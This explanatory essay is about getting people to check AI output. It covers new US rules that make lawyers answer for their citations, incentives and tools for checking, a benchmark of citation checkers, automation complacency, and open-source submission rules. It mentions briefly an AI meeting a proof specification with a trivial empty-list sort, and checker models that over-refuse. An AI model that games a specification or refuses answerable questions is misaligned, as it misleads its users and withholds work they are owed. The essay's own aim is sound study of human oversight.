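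The retracted paper was mainly about where people sign, so its retraction doesn't prove that honesty statements are useless. A well-written one can reduce lying a little. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people who could cheat on their taxes in a game played for real money. Ten of the oaths improved compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect.

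People who hand over unchecked AI output are usually careless rather than dishonest. Someone who believes a citation is real can honestly sign "everything here is true". A statement such as "I opened every case cited here" should work better, because anyone who hasn't would have to lie to sign it. It also reminds honest people of a step they may have forgotten.

### Making lawyers answer for their citations

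Several American states are now writing this kind of statement into law.

| | What the lawyer answers for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Florida court rule** | The cited authorities exist and the filing cites them accurately | Issued in May 2026 |
| **Texas Rule 13** | The signer has verified the filing's accuracy, including that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval in June 2026, with 1 October as the planned start |
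| **California Senate Bill 574** | The lawyer has personally verified every citation in a court filing | Signed in September 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| **California professional conduct rules** | The lawyer has verified that authorities exist and that the filing doesn't misstate them or take them out of context | Proposed, with a second round of comments that closed on 6 August 2026 |

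Florida's rule also explicitly lets courts sanction anyone whose filing doesn't match the statement, according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026).

Under the old Texas rule, people who signed a filing certified that they had read it and that, as far as they knew after reasonable inquiry, it wasn't both groundless and brought in bad faith or to harass. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) keeps the phrase about the signer's knowledge for groundless claims but leaves it out of the new promise of accuracy. A lawyer who checked carefully and still missed an invented case would apparently break the rule, though courts would have to presume good faith and keep any sanction proportionate. The rule also covers people who represent themselves, and it applies whether or not the signer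 used AI. In October, Demir still described it as a proposal.

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 574 on 1 September (Holland & Hart, *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*), and the governor signed it at the end of the month (Law360, *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*). The law requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct its errors. For court filings, the law firm Holland & Knight reads it as covering every citation, whether it comes from AI, a paralegal, a research service or an old brief (quoted in Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). Lawyers must also tell the court when they have used generative AI. ComplexDiscovery expects sanctions to arise mostly under a matching change to California's equivalent of Rule 11.

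The separate professional conduct proposal has become narrower. The first draft would have told lawyers to verify "any output" they used in representing a client (ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*). The revised version would require professional judgement about AI output in general, but limit the duty to verify to cited authorities (State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The narrower duty is easier to obey and enforce, but it deals less directly with an AI argument that cites real cases and misunderstands the client's problem.

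Lawyers already had this duty, and those who ignored it under Rule 11 can ignore the newer rules too. When Oklahoma's highest criminal court adopted a rule on the subject, its presiding judge wrote separately that any lawyer's signature already certifies the citations and quotations (Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule*). One local court in Texas tries to make the statement harder to ignore. Its form, published by Texas Courts, has filers list the AI programs they used and swear, under penalty of perjury, that they reviewed the whole pleading and that it contains no improper citations.

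More specific duties do have a practical advantage. If the law requires lawyers to personally verify each citation, they can't excuse an error by blaming an assistant or a legal research product, and those who read the law know exactly what to do. California's law has not yet taken effect, so it is unknown whether it will change how many citations lawyers open.

### Paying people to check

Employers can reward careful checking directly if they can see it. Huang and colleagues add such a reward to their model of a worker who chooses whether to check AI output.

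The worker in the earlier example has an efficiency of 0.5 at doing the task by hand. Without a reward, checking is worthwhile for this worker only if their alpha, or skill at finding errors, is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. If the employer pays 0.2 per unit of effort, the worker's net cost per unit falls from 1 to 0.8, and the threshold falls to 0.8/5.6, or about 0.14.

A worker with an alpha of 0.16 now starts to check, but not very well. This worker's optimal effort is about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the chance of catching an error 1 − 1/(1 + 2 × 0.16 × 0.18), or about 5.5 per cent. The table compares this worker with one whose alpha is 0.5. The employer's payoff is what remains after paying the reward.

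| | Checking effort | AI errors found | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpha 0.16, no reward** | 0 | 0% | 4.9 |
| **Alpha 0.16, reward** | 0.18 | 5.5% | 5.2 |
| **Alpha 0.5, no reward** | 0.67 | 40% | 7.3 |
| **Alpha 0.5, reward** | 0.87 | 47% | 7.5 |

The reward helps in both cases, but skill at checking makes far more difference. Even with the reward, the employer would do better if the weaker checker did the task by hand, for a payoff of 6.75. Huang and colleagues find that when skill at checking and speed at manual work cost the same to improve, it is usually cheaper to bring a worker up to standard by improving the checking. Their units are arbitrary, so an employer can't use this result to work out what a training course is worth.

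A bonus for correct results works less well in this example. If the employer gives the worker 1 of its own gain whenever the work is correct, the threshold falls only to about 0.163, so the worker with an alpha of 0.16 still doesn't check. But the employer pays the bonus whenever the unchecked output happens to be correct, which lowers its payoff from 4.9 to 4.25.

In real workplaces, the main weakness of a reward for checking is box-ticking. The model assumes that the employer sees how hard the worker checked, but a real employer is more likely to see a ticked box or a record that somebody clicked on a link. With the reward, the worker with an alpha of 0.16 gains less than 0.01 by checking honestly rather than not checking, but gains 0.2 by claiming full effort and doing nothing. The Chinese company that demanded 200 chatbot queries a month got many pointless ones, and a quota for ticks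 would probably have the same result.

Employers who reward checking can make it harder to fake by asking for something that only checking produces, such as the marked printouts that one sanctioned Texas lawyer said he now required. They can also plant errors, much as airport security systems sometimes show screeners an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag to test whether they notice it. A firm could put a few false figures into draft reports, reward staff for finding them, and remove any they miss before the client sees the report. But staff might start looking for the kind of errors the firm plants and neglect others.

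### Making the check cheaper

Making checking easier needs no supervision, and in the model it can increase checking more than a modest reward does. If a better tool made checking half as much work, the threshold for the same worker would fall from 0.18 to about 0.09. The worker with an alpha of 0.16 would then check as hard as possible and find 24 per cent of the AI's errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

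The simplest way to make checking easier is to link to the exact passage in the source. "The contract ends on 31 March (clause 14.2)" takes seconds to check. A link to the whole sixty-page contract saves much less work. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations from an AI system reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it in other cases. For example, three paragraphs of fluent reasoning about the contract may make a wrong date more convincing.

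Software can do some of the checking. A developer can run hundreds of automated tests in the time it takes to read one page of code. But tests find only the faults somebody thought to test for. If the same AI system wrote both the code and the tests, both may be based on the same misunderstanding.

Machine-checked proofs are the strongest version of this. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Once it accepts the proof, nobody needs to read the steps, but somebody still needs to read the statement that was proved. Suppose a developer asks AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. To rule that out, the developer would also need to ask for a proof that the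 output contains every item from the original list.

### How good are automatic citation checkers?

Most office documents have no tests or formal proofs, but software can look up their references. The 2026 legal benchmark by Liu and colleagues is a good guide to how well this works. They took 1,000 excerpts from court briefs written before 2022, altered citations in half of them, and added 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided in a case. They tested checkers on 390 of these items.

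GPT-5 found 84 per cent of errors with search tools, up from 58 per cent without them. The last two rows of the table below apply the earlier error rates to a brief with 98 sound citations and two false ones.

| | GPT-5 with search tools | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 84% | 63% |
| Flags that were correct | 41% | 76% |
| Sound citations flagged in the brief | About 39 | About 6 |
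| Chance of missing at least one of the two false citations | 29% | 61% |

The figures for the brief are rough because they assume that the test items had the same mix of true and false citations as the whole collection, that each false alarm fell on a different citation and that the two false citations were equally easy to find. Even so, they show a trade-off between the two tools. A lawyer using GPT-5 would have to look up about 40 citations instead of 100. With Claude Code, the lawyer would have to look up only seven or eight, but would miss a false citation more often. Newer models may well leave fewer citations to look up and also miss fewer false ones.

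Some false alarms come from gaps in the databases. The test contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, flagged 66 per cent of them as errors, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that the case didn't exist. GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent and often found the case elsewhere. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, which were written before chatbots were available. GPT-5 ran out of steps before reaching over a third of the missed errors that the researchers examined.

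Combining two cheap checkers reduces citation errors. Demir asked language models to pick the option that stated what a cited case had decided, then asked a decision model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Accepting the language model's choice only when the decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations, though a person would have to check the answers on which the two disagreed. The best decision model was as accurate as the best language model in the test at about one fifty-fifth of the cost, so a court could afford to run such a check on every filing. Decision models are sometimes overcautious, and the most careful one rejected every option in 26 per cent of the questions that had a right answer.

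### Does a first check by machine make people check less?

Automated help probably does make people check less, but the result can still be better. In Skitka's study, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to report than students without one, yet they responded correctly to more events overall (89 of 100, compared with 84). At the software company that doubled its output, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as automated review spread, although that study couldn't show that one caused the other.

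Whether adding a machine check catches more errors overall depends on how careful the person was before. If a machine finds a share *m* of the errors and a person then finds a share *h* of those left over, together they find *m* + (1 − *m*)*h*. Suppose a lawyer used to find 40 per cent of false citations without help. A machine that finds 63 per cent improves on that even if the lawyer stops checking altogether. But a lawyer who used to find 90 per cent must still find 73 per cent of the errors the machine missed to keep the total at 90, and those are likely to be the hard ones.

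Complacency is more dangerous when people misunderstand what a tool has checked. GPT-5 caught most invented cases but only about half of the wrong page numbers. A green tick beside a citation might mean only that the case exists, but a busy lawyer might assume it means the case supports the argument. The tool should therefore show both what it has checked and what it hasn't.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation can also help. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. For example, a lawyer could write down what a case decided before looking at the checker's verdict. This uses up some of the time the tool saved, so it makes most sense for the few citations on which the argument depends.

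### Trust in one's team

If colleagues can say "AI wrote this and I'm not sure about clause 14" without embarrassment, the next reader knows which part to check. Niederhoffer and colleagues found less workslop in teams where people can admit to using AI, raise concerns about quality and ask for feedback without stigma. They write that this kind of trust "reduced workslop by 61%".

The survey can't show that trust reduced workslop, because nobody gave some teams more trust and compared them with the rest. The influence could run the other way. The same article describes workslop causing mistrust, including an engineer who resented his team's AI-written code so much that he left with two days' notice. Employees also rated both their team and their own work, so those who felt good about their job may have rated both generously.

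Workload alone could produce the whole difference. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 employees have enough time and 1,000 are overloaded. In the first group, 8 per cent send workslop and 80 per cent trust their team. In the second, 50 per cent send workslop and only 20 per cent trust their team. Trust has no effect on anyone's work in this example.

| | Trust their team | Don't trust their team |
|---|---|---|
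| Employees with enough time | 800, of whom 64 send workslop | 200, of whom 16 send workslop |
| Overloaded employees | 200, of whom 100 send workslop | 800, of whom 400 send workslop |
| Share who send workslop | 16.4% | 41.6% |

Workslop is 61 per cent less common among people who trust their team, but this is only a correlation. A trust-building workshop would not reduce workslop, though hiring more people would. The earlier finding that people who feel competent and in control of AI are half as likely to produce workslop is also only a correlation.

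Trust can even reduce checking if everyone assumes that a colleague has done it. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulation study in which crews of two were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. In that study, prompting people to verify the system was less effective than explaining automation bias and encouraging them to verify. A team might therefore benefit more from a clear rule about who checks what than from adding a second person. Niederhoffer and colleagues recommend explicit review processes alongside trust.

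### Putting the burden on the submitter

Open-source software projects publish their code and let almost anyone propose changes. Maintainers, often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. AI lets a stranger produce a plausible change in minutes, while a maintainer may need an hour to find out that it is wrong. Several projects have responded by requiring submitters to check their changes before a maintainer reviews them.

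LLVM, which makes tools for building software, lets contributors use AI but expects them to read and check everything it produces before they ask for a review. They must also be able to answer questions about the change. Under the guidelines for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, only a person can add the line that certifies a contribution, and that person takes full responsibility for any AI-written code. Gentoo and QEMU went further and refused AI-generated contributions, partly over copyright concerns.

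These rules differ from a signature on a report because maintainers can refuse the work. A maintainer who suspects that nobody has read a change can ask one question about it and close the proposal if the answer is poor. The submitter then gets nothing, and the maintainer has spent five minutes instead of an hour. Most managers can't refuse a report this way, because they asked for it and need it by a deadline.

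Rejecting poor submissions still takes time when there are many of them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 were real. If each false report took an hour to dismiss, the maintainers would have spent more than 19 hours for every real flaw. They stopped paying in January 2026, which removed the incentive to send in guesses but also gave careful researchers less reason to help.

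There is little evidence on how well the entry rules work. A project can count the changes it rejects, but not the ones that people improved or never sent because of the rules. Strict rules may also put off honest beginners, who can't always explain their code even when they wrote it themselves.

In theoretical computer science, some researchers present checking as their own contribution. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method always finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices, which solves a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by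 AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

Simplifying a proof is good evidence of having checked it, because it is very hard to shorten an argument one doesn't understand. The three researchers also had strong reasons to be careful. Other specialists were certain to go through a solution to such a famous problem line by line, and an error would have embarrassed the researchers whoever had the idea. They had little to lose by saying that AI found the solution, since the result was just as valuable and readers could test it for themselves.

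One paper by three experts doesn't show how carefully the rest of the field checks, and few workplaces offer the same conditions. The analyst's contract summary, for example, will have one reader, who asked for it to avoid reading the contract.
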